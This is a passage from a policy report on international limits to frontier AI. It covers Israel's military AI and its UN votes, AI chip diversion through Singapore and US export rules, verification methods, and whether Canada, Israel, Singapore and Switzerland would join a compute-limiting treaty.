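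The army replied that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It called Lavender a database that helps analysts compare intelligence sources, and said analysts must examine each target independently. In both accounts, the system exists and holds information on suspected militants, but they differ on whether officers treated its output as a decision. No independent investigator is publicly known to have examined the software or its records, so its error rate and the number of people killed because of it remain unconfirmed.

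A cap on training compute would do nothing about Lavender or the Gospel. Scoring people from phone records and other data takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed for a frontier model. The Arabic language model is a closer case, although the reports did not give its size. At two tokens per Arabic word, 100 billion words make 200 billion tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the rule of thumb used earlier for Apertus gives:

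6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^11) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP

A model with 8 billion parameters would need just under 10^22 operations to train. The larger version would be big enough to need approval and monitoring under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, so Unit 8200 might have to tell foreign officials about it. California's threshold is over a thousand times higher, so it would not apply to either model.

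### Microsoft's withdrawal

The Israeli army depends heavily on American companies for computing. By March 2024, its use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen to nearly 200 times the level of the week before the Hamas attack of October 2023, according to a February 2025 Associated Press report.

In August 2025 *The Guardian*, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, many of them on servers in the Netherlands. Microsoft investigated and said on 25 September that it had found evidence for parts of the report. It switched off some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry, because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Its other Israeli contracts continued.

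An Israeli official said Microsoft's decision did not harm operations. According to *The Guardian*, the unit had already moved the recordings and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. If so, Israel could replace Microsoft within weeks, but only with another American company.

Israel had tried to prevent this kind of withdrawal in Nimbus, its $1.2 billion government cloud contract with Google and Amazon. Leaked documents reported in October 2025 suggest that the contract bars the companies from suspending services because of how Israel uses them. Such a clause may protect Israel if a company changes its policy, but it would not protect against a US government order like the one that suspended Anthropic's models in June 2026.

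### What Israel has signed and opposed

The table lists the main texts on military AI, plus the Council of Europe convention. REAIM is a series of summits on responsible military AI started by the Netherlands and South Korea.

| Date | Text | What it does | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | REAIM call to action, The Hague | Promotes responsible military use; not binding | Attended but did not sign |
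| 1 November 2023 | UN committee resolution on autonomous weapons | Asks for governments' views and a report | Abstained |
| November 2023 | US-led political declaration on military AI | Recommends testing, training and senior oversight; not binding | Endorsed |
| 5 September 2024 | Council of Europe AI convention | Binding, but excludes national defence | Signed |
| 1 December 2025 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons | Asks for work towards an instrument, with a view to negotiations | Against |
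| 1 December 2025 | UN resolution on military AI | Sets up informal talks in Geneva | Against |
| 1 December 2025 | UN resolution on AI in nuclear command | Demands human control of nuclear command systems | Against |
| November 2026 | Geneva conference on conventional weapons | Starts two years of work on autonomous weapons | Opposed binding rules |

Israel also appears not to have endorsed the later REAIM texts from Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026. The two texts it did accept leave its army free to act as before, because the American declaration has no inspections or penalties and the European convention does not cover defence.

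In its December 2025 resolution on military AI, the General Assembly asked for very little. The Dutch delegate had proposed three days of discussion and a gradual process without "a fixed endpoint", according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). Israel, the United States, Russia, North Korea and Burundi still voted against the resolution, which passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Russia explained at length that it considered the text too Western and too focused on risk, but Israel may have had quite different reasons.

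Israel voted against the resolution on nuclear command. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists nine opponents, including the United States, Russia, Britain and France. Those four have declared nuclear arsenals, but Israel has not confirmed that it has one. The vote does not show whether Israel uses AI in a nuclear command system.

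Loyalty to Washington explains part of this record. According to the UN, Israel opposed seven disarmament texts adopted that day, on subjects from AI to outer space. The United States opposed them too. But Israel has sometimes been more reluctant than the United States. In 2023, according to the UN, it was one of eight countries that abstained on the first autonomous weapons resolution, while the United States voted in favour. Israel also did not sign the call to action in The Hague, which the United States supported. American approval would therefore not be enough to bring Israel into an agreement on military AI.

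The most recent test of Israel's willingness to accept limits was the talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on a text in a Dutch-chaired expert group in September 2026. At the review conference in November, around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names the United States, Russia and Israel among the arms producers that opposed them.

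The result was a compromise reached under a Swiss president, Julien Thorneycroft. Experts have two years to write an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Israel went along with a process that may or may not produce a binding instrument, a softer position than its UN votes suggest.

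### Why Israel might refuse

Israel relies on better technology to offset its neighbours' larger populations. Since 2008, US law has required the government to protect this advantage when it sells arms in the Middle East. Israeli officers are therefore likely to judge any AI limit by whether it narrows Israel's technological lead.

A training cap could narrow Israel's military advantage even though Israel trains no frontier models. The Israeli army benefits from early access to the best American systems. If a treaty stopped those systems from improving, developers of open-weight models could catch up, and Iran could download something nearly as good. A cap without limits on publishing strong models might therefore help Israel's adversaries catch up.

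Israel also distrusts the UN, and the December 2025 votes help explain why. One resolution, passed by 145 votes to 6 with 30 abstentions, reaffirmed the importance of Israel joining the NPT and opening all its nuclear sites to inspectors. UN Watch, an advocacy group that accuses the UN of bias, complains in *2025 UNGA Resolutions on Israel vs. Rest of the World* (2025) that the text singles out Israel and ignores Iran's nuclear activities. The resolution's supporters can answer that Israel is the only state in the region outside the treaty. Either way, an Israeli government would be very reluctant to let a UN body inspect its data centres.

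Israel also objects to texts that are not about Israel. On 2 November 2026 a General Assembly committee voted 180 to 2 for a resolution from Pakistan and Belarus that encourages regional agreements on conventional arms. Only India and Israel voted against it, according to ETV Bharat's *India, Israel Vote Against UNGA Draft On Regional Conventional Arms Control* (2026). This time the United States did not vote with Israel. The resolution says that states with larger military capabilities have a "special responsibility" for regional agreements, wording that Israel could expect others to use against it.

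Secrecy is the hardest problem for an inspector. In the 1960s Israel hid the plutonium plant at Dimona from visiting American experts. Other governments would remember this if Israel declared that a military data centre contained nothing forbidden.

### Why it might accept a training cap

Israel does little frontier training, so a high cap on training compute would barely restrict its companies for now. At the speeds achieved in training Apertus, the roughly 4,500 H100s that Israel's national supercomputer budget could buy would take two to more than three years to reach California's threshold.

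Israel would also find it hard to refuse limits if the United States insisted on them. The United States gives it $3.8 billion in military aid a year under an agreement that runs to 2028. In January 2026 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he wanted to end this aid within a decade, but Israel would still need American aircraft and chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that let 18 allies buy advanced AI chips without a limit, and Israel was not one of them. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

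American pressure has already changed Israeli policy on military technology. In 2000 Israel cancelled the sale of an airborne radar system to China and later paid compensation. A few years later, Washington objected to Israeli work on Harpy drones that China had bought. Israel gave way again and in 2007 passed a stricter law on defence exports. Israel lost money and a customer in these cases, and it would lose less from a training cap today. But they are imperfect evidence that it would accept limits on AI, because giving up a sale is easier than admitting inspectors.

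A cap would restrict some of Israel's neighbours more than Israel. Chatham House reports that the United Arab Emirates is hosting a one-gigawatt computing cluster for OpenAI's Stargate project, enough for about a million chips at one kilowatt each. Saudi Arabia wants at least $20 billion of AI investment. Israel ranks ninth in AI capacity in the 2024 ranking that Chatham House uses, ahead of Saudi Arabia (14th) and the Emirates (20th), so a freeze might preserve its lead.

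Israel would benefit less than it may seem from limits on training frontier models elsewhere in the region. The United Arab Emirates has had diplomatic relations with Israel since 2020, and American companies are closely involved in its AI computing cluster. Iran worries Israel much more, but it is unlikely to train a frontier model soon. A treaty would therefore limit Iran only if it controlled who can obtain finished models.

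### Terms Israel would probably want

Israel's published positions are mostly about weapons, so we have to infer its terms for a training cap from its past behaviour. It would probably insist that the United States join first, that a body outside the UN run the inspections, and that military sites stay closed. It has accepted a similar division in nuclear matters, where IAEA inspectors have for decades checked an American-supplied research reactor at Soreq but have not had access to Dimona. An AI treaty could likewise open the national supercomputer and Nvidia's Israel-1 to inspection, but not the army's computers.

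Whether such an exemption is safe depends on the cap on training compute. Suppose the United States certified that the Israeli army owned no more than 2,000 H100s. At the speed measured for Apertus, those chips would need almost five years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, so secretly breaking a cap of that size would be impractical. But they could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 18 days, so under a cap as low as the one Scher and colleagues propose, other parties would have good reason to demand access to the base. China might also doubt the American count, since Israel is an ally of the United States.

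Limits on weapons would need different terms. Israel would want to keep missile defences that must react within seconds, and to go on selling weapons with some autonomy. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest, according to Anews. The Harpy drone searches by itself for enemy radars rather than people, so it might be restricted but not banned. Israel could perhaps accept such a rule if governments enforced it through their own weapons reviews. It would find it far harder to accept foreign access to its targeting software, but without that access nobody outside the army could settle the dispute over Lavender.

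## Do trading hubs weaken or help enforce AI chip controls?

Singapore has both weakened AI chip controls and helped enforce them. Prosecutors there accuse traders of lying to suppliers about who would use a large number of AI servers, which passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia. But Singapore's police opened the case themselves, without an American request. The government enforces controls that groups of countries have agreed on, but not American chip controls as such, so Singapore could probably give more help to an agreement to limit frontier AI than it now gives Washington.

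### How controlled chips reach the wrong buyer

The United States began restricting sales of the most powerful AI chips to China in 2022. Diversion means moving such chips to a buyer or place that the rules don't allow, and it can start with a normal business arrangement. For example, a company might order servers through its Singapore office, pay for them there and have the factory ship them to a data centre in another country. This arrangement is legal, but the authorities in Singapore never see the servers.

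Suppliers therefore ask buyers to state who will use the equipment and where. *Mission to smuggle $170 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed*, published by Help Net Security in 2026, describes an American case in which the buyers allegedly lied about this. In October 2023 a man claiming to represent a Thai company ordered 750 servers, 600 of them with controlled chips, and certified that they were not for China. The sale fell through because the chip manufacturer could not verify that the servers had a real user in Thailand. A second order, for 500 servers through another Thai company, also fell through. Three men now face charges.

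Resale makes these checks harder. A supplier may confirm that its customer has a data centre, but the customer can sell the servers to a second company, which ships them to a third. Each sale can add another country whose police see only part of the route.

A Chinese company can train a model without importing chips by renting them in a Malaysian data centre, sending its data over the internet and downloading the finished model. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* notes that selling this remote access to Chinese technology companies was not illegal until the American government acted in November 2026.

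### How many chips reach China?

The best-known estimate comes from a 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They relied mainly on press reports and other public evidence, and had to judge how much smuggling went unreported.

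Other figures come from particular deals. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to conclude that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in three months. At the H100 price used earlier, that would be about 32,000 chips, or fewer if the sellers charged a premium. According to Reuters' *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*, American prosecutors have charged three people associated with the server maker Supermicro with helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of AI technology. No court has tested that claim yet, and it covers only one alleged scheme.

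The uncertainty matters for a training limit. At the speed measured for Apertus, 10,000 H100s would need almost five years to complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, while 140,000 would need about four months. The smuggled chips are probably not all in one place, so four months is a lower limit. An inspectorate that knew only this range could not tell whether the smuggled chips were a minor problem or enough to train a frontier model.

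### Billed in Singapore, delivered elsewhere

In one quarter of 2024, Nvidia attributed 22 percent of its revenue to Singapore. Products physically delivered there accounted for less than 1 percent of its revenue, according to the *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025) from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry. Nvidia's revenue that quarter was about $35 billion, so it billed customers in Singapore for roughly $7.7 billion but delivered goods worth less than $350 million there. Tan told parliament in February 2025 that international companies often centralise their billing in one office.

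The gap is therefore a poor measure of smuggling. Most of the $7.7 billion may well have paid for chips in legal data centres elsewhere. But the 1 percent figure doesn't rule out smuggling through Singapore. The servers in the criminal case came from companies such as Dell and Supermicro, which build Nvidia's chips into their own products. Nvidia's sales to Dell presumably don't count as deliveries to Singapore, even if Dell later ships a server there.

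Outsiders can no longer use Nvidia's accounts to track the gap between sales billed to Singapore and goods shipped there. Reuters reported that the company sorted revenue for its 2026 financial year by the location of customers' headquarters, and that the United States, Taiwan and China made up 98 percent. Singapore now barely appears in the figures, although the goods may still take the same routes.

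### The server fraud case

After an anonymous tip, Singapore's police and customs officers carried out raids on 26 February 2025 and arrested nine people. Prosecutors charged three of them the next day. K Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said that servers from Dell and Supermicro had come to Singapore and gone on to Malaysia. He did not know whether they had stayed there, because "We have no visibility beyond our borders" (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). He asked Malaysia and the United States for information.

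Prosecutors' main charges allege that between November 2023 and February 2025, executives of a group of companies called Aperia falsely told the suppliers Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Fraud of this kind carries up to 20 years in prison. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* reports that the police also seized about S$1 million and barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million.

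By 13 November 2026, prosecutors had charged five people and six companies, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy*. The newest defendants are an executive and two companies that acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions. They are charged with money laundering because prosecutors allege that the servers were the proceeds of fraud. They are due back in court on 4 January 2027, and the cases against the other four people are pending.

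Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* values the 917 servers at just over US$100 million, or roughly $110,000 each. Eight H100s, the usual number in a large AI server, would cost about $250,000 on their own. Unless Aperia sold very cheaply, many of the servers must have held fewer or weaker chips. This is consistent with the authorities having said only that the servers may contain Nvidia chips.

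The case shows that a hub can punish diversion without adopting American controls, but the process is slow. The first defendants have waited almost two years, while a buyer with enough chips could finish a large training run in a few months.

### Megaspeed and the two investigations

Singapore is also investigating Megaspeed, a local cloud company that buys servers and rents out computing power. Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). The police want to know whether servers it declared as bound for Malaysia went somewhere else. American investigators suspect it helped Chinese companies get Nvidia technology. The company says its business was lawful, and neither country is known to have charged it.

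The US and Singapore investigated Megaspeed separately for months. The US Commerce Department began its investigation in 2024, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. Singapore's police began theirs in February 2025 and learned of the US interest only that June, when US officials came to inspect the company with Singaporean officers. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the same month.

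Cooperation between Singapore and the US remained poor afterwards. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* reports that Singapore repeatedly asked the US Justice Department and the FBI for help in getting records from Supermicro, and received little. The police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had made false declarations. They warned her for playing down her role in the company, and the authorities barred her from returning to Singapore. The police are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

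Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, acknowledged that the United States might have good reasons for withholding information, CNA reported. US authorities were running their own criminal investigation. But some of the records that could show where the servers went were in the United States, so the US delayed Singapore's enforcement efforts even though it wants stricter enforcement.

### Whose rules does a hub enforce?

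Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act requires permits to export, tranship or broker goods on a national list. The list follows four multilateral regimes, including the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries coordinate controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. The act also implements UN measures. American chip controls go further than these regimes, and Singapore has no legal duty to enforce them. But lying about a shipment can be a crime under Singapore's own law, even if the lie was meant to evade another country's controls.

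Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, defended the choice not to copy other countries' export controls by telling parliament that 200 countries could each invent their own. The American record supports him. The United States issued a worldwide chip rule in January 2025 and abandoned it four months later. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs the American controls, eased its policy on some sales to China in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A hub that copied American rules would have had to keep rewriting its law, and China would have seen it as siding with the United States.

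The other three countries have different powers.

| | Main law on civilian exports | What it follows | Power that could reach AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Export and Import Permits Act | Multilateral lists, plus a separate entry for goods of US origin | Narrowing the general permit under which most US-origin goods can leave |
| Israel | A 2006 order on goods with military uses | The Wassenaar list, although Israel is not a member | Licences from the economy ministry |
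| Singapore | Strategic Goods (Control) Act | Four multilateral regimes and UN measures | Charges for fraud and false declarations |
| Switzerland | Goods Control Act | Multilateral lists | A separate law for adopting sanctions of the UN or of main trading partners |

Canada comes closest to enforcing American controls. Most American goods can enter Canada without an export licence, and a separate entry in Canadian law helps stop buyers from using the country to get around those controls. The government could probably tighten that entry for AI chips without a new act of parliament. Switzerland has used its sanctions law to follow the European Union on Russia, but using it to follow the United States against China would be much harder to reconcile with neutrality. Israel has the legal tools to enforce controls, and its earlier disputes with Washington over arms sales to China give it a strong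 reason to use them.

### From the diffusion rule to the November rule

The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three groups. Canada was one of 18 favoured countries. Israel, Singapore and Switzerland were in a middle group of about 150, and China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes were in the bottom group. Tan told parliament that the American government had not explained how a country could move up.

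The limits used a measure called total processing performance (TPP). For an ordinary calculation, it is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

990 × 16 = 15,840 TPP

Without special arrangements, each middle-group country could import about 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 H100s, by the end of 2027. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) reports that a local company that passed a security review could get more than six times its country's allowance. Small orders, such as those from universities, did not need a licence. All four countries could have built useful research computers, but only Canada could have planned a very large private cluster without seeking US approval.

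The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally withdrew it on 19 November 2026 in a new regulation aimed at remote rental. Anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere now needs a licence if they know that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 758 H100s) to companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries. Several sites count as one if they share their computing, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster. Data centres that already provide such access have 90 days to get a licence.

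At the speed measured for Apertus, 758 chips would take about 13 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The new limit is therefore strict enough to prevent frontier training on legally rented chips, unless BIS grants a licence. But the same chips could reach 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling Scher and colleagues proposed, in about 47 days.

The regulation may also be open to challenge in court. BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was outside its rules, and it had supported a bill that would have given it more authority (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

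The regulation also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which Washington considers more likely than most countries to be used to divert chips. In reviewing applications, BIS will look at how well the country controls exports and cooperates with American investigators, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they or their suppliers file monthly reports on each transaction.

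Canada, Israel and Switzerland are not among the five, but the regulation still affects Israel. Chip factories now need a licence to deliver some advanced chips unless the chips' designer has approved or authorised status. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that companies based in Israel cannot qualify as authorised, so Israeli designers without prior approval face immediate disruption. Canadian and Swiss designers can qualify.

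Israel and Singapore, but not Canada or Switzerland, were early members of Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains. Other early members were Australia, Britain, India, Japan, Qatar, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The group promotes cooperation on minerals, chips and computing, but membership doesn't guarantee access to American technology. Singapore signed another American declaration on AI supply chains days before Washington put the country on the licensing list.

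### What a hub could add to an agreement

Matching customs data would be the easiest way for trading hubs to help enforce the controls. Suppose American records show 100 servers leaving for Singapore, and Singapore's show the same 100 going on to Malaysia. If a Malaysian data centre reports receiving only 60, inspectors could identify the missing 40, but only with serial numbers, because a customs form that lists only "computer equipment" doesn't identify a server. All three governments would also need to answer quickly, which did not happen in the Megaspeed case.

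A chip register would record each chip's serial number, owner and location. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November that the country already knows "exactly how they are deployed" in its data centres, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Malaysia has required permits for exporting American AI chips since July 2025. Its trade minister has since said that data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

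Site checks would show whether the register was accurate, and inspectors would not have to count every chip. If 5 percent of the registered chips were missing and inspectors picked 60 at random, their chance of finding at least one missing would be:

1 − 0.95^60 = 0.95, or 95 percent

If only 1 percent of the chips were missing, inspectors would need to check about 300. The owner must not learn in advance which chips they will pick, or have time to borrow replacements. Sampling a register cannot reveal unregistered chips, so inspectors would still need sales records from Nvidia and the server makers.

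The time a chip takes to answer a message could also help show where it is. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne described one such method in a 2024 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. A trusted computer sends a chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so a chip that answers a computer in Singapore within 4 milliseconds can be at most 400 kilometres away. It can't be in Beijing, because a signal would need about 45 milliseconds to get there and back, but it could be in the Malaysian state of Johor, just across the strait. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because a busy network can also cause delays.

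Neither a register nor a location check would catch remote rental, because the chips stay where they should be. To detect it, data centres would have to record who their customers are and how much computing each one uses. Singapore could require this under its own law and let inspectors compare records from different operators to check whether a customer is splitting a large project among them. Many customers would object, because usage records can reveal a company's plans.

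### The cost to a hub's trade

Singapore's trade is about three times the size of its GDP, so extra checks on cargo could be expensive if they spread beyond AI servers. If Singapore acted alone, some traders would use another port. Its reputation for treating all countries alike would also suffer if it passed details of Chinese customers to Washington.

The American licences already burden local companies such as the telecoms operator Singtel, which need permission to buy chips that an American competitor can import under the exemption. "So two companies in the same building in Singapore could face quite different rules," the economist Ramkishen Rajan said in The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*. However, Singtel expects the effect to be minimal and says its AI service is for Singapore only and re-exports no chips. It has already installed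 4 of the service's 6 megawatts.

Wong thought Singapore could manage a fall in transhipment and was more concerned about getting chips for local use. This suggests a possible bargain in which Singapore tracks and inspects chips in return for reliable access to them. Singapore and the United States have started to discuss something similar. CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* reports that they will work on practical steps to give users in Singapore "continued trusted access" to American technology.

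An agreement that included China would make such a bargain easier for Singapore to accept. Singapore's officers would be checking that everyone kept to the same limit, rather than helping one power keep chips from another. Malaysia and other competing ports would have to apply the same rules, so traders would gain less by moving there. China would also have to help trace chips that had reached Chinese companies, which no hub can force it to do.

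## Would these states join a restraint agreement early, or broker one?

Canada, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland are unlikely to accept binding limits on frontier AI before the United States does. A country that joined early would face the drawbacks of the limits without the main benefit, reliable access to American models and chips. These four states have a better chance of helping others negotiate an agreement. But in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to discuss AI risks directly, so those two countries have less need of anyone to carry messages between them.

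### What the drafts offer other states

Under the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, other states would accept much the same limits as the United States and China but have far less power. The governing council begins with those two countries and decides by consensus. Other members may suggest amendments, which the council can ignore. Any amendment the council adopts takes effect for everyone, so Canada could join under one limit on training and later be bound by a lower one.

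A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would have to hand over its larger chip clusters or permanently disable them. Staying out would also be risky. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders, whose existing chips would be out of date within a few years. If any country tried to build superintelligence, members could sabotage its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them.

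Members would get less under the draft than they would probably want in return. They could normally buy chips and keep running existing models, but the draft's article on model testing gives them no access to models they did not train unless the owner allows it. An order like the American suspension of June 2026 could therefore still cut off a member that had kept all its promises.

Switzerland would feel the training limits at once. The larger version of Apertus is well above the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, but the smaller version stays below it:

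6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

That is still far above the 10^22 threshold for supervision. Before training even this small model, the Swiss team would have had to submit its code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the supercomputer.

People could keep using the finished Apertus because the ceiling applies to new training, but the draft also limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP. That would be enough to train the larger Apertus on about 240 billion more tokens, under 2 percent of its original training data. The developers of SEA-LION would face the same limit because they build on foreign open models. The treaty's technical body could exempt work such as medical AI or safety testing, but the United States or China could veto any exemption.

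*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposed a milder bargain modelled on the NPT. An international AI agency would check how each country regulated its largest training runs, and only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. The threshold for regulation would start at 10^26 FLOP and rise over time. Apertus would be exempt, and present estimates suggest that every model Cohere has trained would be too. Developers above the threshold might have to assess the risks before training and let independent testers examine the model before release. The proposal is closer to a licensing system than a halt, because a company that satisfied the regulators could keep building larger models.

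Belfield thinks chips are easier to control than nuclear goods. Many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each controlled nuclear item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He would build the agency from the network of AI safety institutes, to which Canada and Singapore belong, and the series of AI summits, which Switzerland will host next. The plan is weakest on China, because withholding chips puts less pressure on a country that is learning to make its own.

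Finke recommends that a limit last for a fixed period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for continuing development safely. A member could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one. The short notice would make joining less risky for a small state, but the United States and China could leave just as quickly. Switzerland might cancel a model, only for both of them to resume training a few months later.

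### When would joining pay?

A simple condition brings these considerations together. A state gains by joining if

A + p × L > f × V + C

- A is the value of guaranteed access to permitted models and chips, compared with the access the state would have outside the agreement.
- p is how much the state's membership lowers the chance of a catastrophe, and L is what the state would lose in one.
- f is the chance of reaching the frontier that the state gives up, and V is what reaching it would be worth.
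- C is the cost of the limits to the state's companies, research and defence.

The table applies this to Canada and Israel, with values as percentages of one year's GDP. The numbers are illustrative assumptions, since nobody has measured these quantities. In this example, a catastrophe would cost ten years of GDP (L = 1,000) and reaching the frontier would be worth half a year of GDP (V = 50).

| | Canada, joining with the US and China | Canada, joining before them | Israel, army included | Israel, army exempt |
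|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access (A) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Harm prevented (p × L) | 0.1% × 1,000 = 1 | 0.02% × 1,000 = 0.2 | 0.05% × 1,000 = 0.5 | 0.025% × 1,000 = 0.25 |
| Frontier chance lost (f × V) | 1% × 50 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5% × 50 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cost of limits (C) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Net gain | +1 | −1.8 | −2.75 | 0 |

Canada's cost of 1.5 percent of GDP is somewhat more than the cost of losing Cohere, which would be about 1 percent of GDP at the valuation the company is seeking. Israel's cost is 4 percent of GDP. Defence accounts for 3 points of that, equal to about a third of Israel's yearly military spending.

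With these numbers, Canada gains if it joins alongside the United States and China but loses if it joins first, because an agreement among smaller countries cannot guarantee access to American models. Joining first would be worthwhile only if Canada's membership lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points. If the total risk were 10 percent, a figure Scher and colleagues use in their argument, Canada would have to remove more than a fiftieth of it. That would be a large reduction for a country without a frontier developer to achieve, though it might be possible if Canada's example led many other countries to join.

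Exempting the army removes the largest disadvantage for Israel. But other countries would then trust the agreement less, so the table also halves the amount of harm that Israel's membership prevents, and the resulting gain is zero.

Access would matter more to Singapore, since it now needs American licences for advanced chips. How much Switzerland would lose depends mostly on whether the ceiling allows new versions of Apertus.

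The condition leaves out the possibility that Washington would punish a country for joining early, or for staying out of a treaty that Washington supported. L also includes only losses at home, so a government that cared about people elsewhere would use a higher value.

### The problem with cheap promises

When a country gives up little by joining a restraint agreement, its joining has little effect on anyone else. Suppose Canada promised never to train a model above 10^26 FLOP. Canada would give up almost nothing for now, but the promise would give OpenAI or a Chinese developer no reason to slow down.

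A state can partly get around this by offering more than its own restraint. Canada could ban foreign companies from doing oversized training runs in its data centres, including the one Meta is funding in Alberta. Singapore could track chips that pass through or stay in the country. These promises would be more useful because they would directly affect American and Chinese companies, but they would also cost more because those companies could take their business elsewhere.

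A country could also sign early but make its obligations depend on what others do. Switzerland might accept a training limit that took effect only after the United States, China and a set number of other states had ratified it. Switzerland could then show support without stopping its own researchers before other countries stopped theirs. Such conditions can also block a treaty. The nuclear test ban treaty, opened for signature in 1996, has still not entered into force because 44 named states, including Canada, Israel and Switzerland, must all ratify it first. An AI treaty would need a shorter list of required states to avoid the same delay.

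### What they have signed so far

The table leaves out the military texts, which matter mainly for Israel. It shows signatures, not ratifications.

| Text | Purpose | Canada | Israel | Singapore | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Cooperation on frontier AI risks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Work on thresholds for severe risks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
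| Council of Europe AI convention, open since September 2024 | Protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Yes, February 2025 | Yes, September 2024 | No | Yes, March 2025 |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Testing and a possible international institution | Yes | Not at launch | Yes | Not at launch |
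| French-led Paris declaration, November 2026 | Common methods for evaluating models | Yes | Not at launch | Not at launch | Not at launch |
| US-led supply-chain declaration, November 2026 | Securing the supply chains behind AI | No | Yes | Yes | No |

None of these texts limits the size of a training run. The United States signed every text in the table that Israel signed. Canada and Singapore have both signed texts that the United States did not, such as the September 2026 Call, but all of those were non-binding. This record suggests that they would give political support early, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they would accept inspections.

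The Council of Europe convention is the only treaty in the table. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. It lets countries outside Europe join the convention, so Canada and Israel could sign. The convention enters into force after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members.

Parties to the convention must make sure public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If a welfare office used AI to decide who receives benefits, for example, the state would have to assess the risks, document how the system worked, and give people who lost their benefits a way to challenge the decision.

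The convention would do very little to restrain frontier development. It excludes national defence and leaves most of the private sector to each government. It also mostly leaves out research on unreleased systems, so it would rarely apply to a training run. Parties must consider whether to ban or suspend certain uses of AI, but each decides for itself. They report to one another at a regular conference, which has no inspectors. The convention is useful for a restraint agreement mainly as evidence that European and non-European states can negotiate binding rules together.

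### Coalition, bargain or independence?

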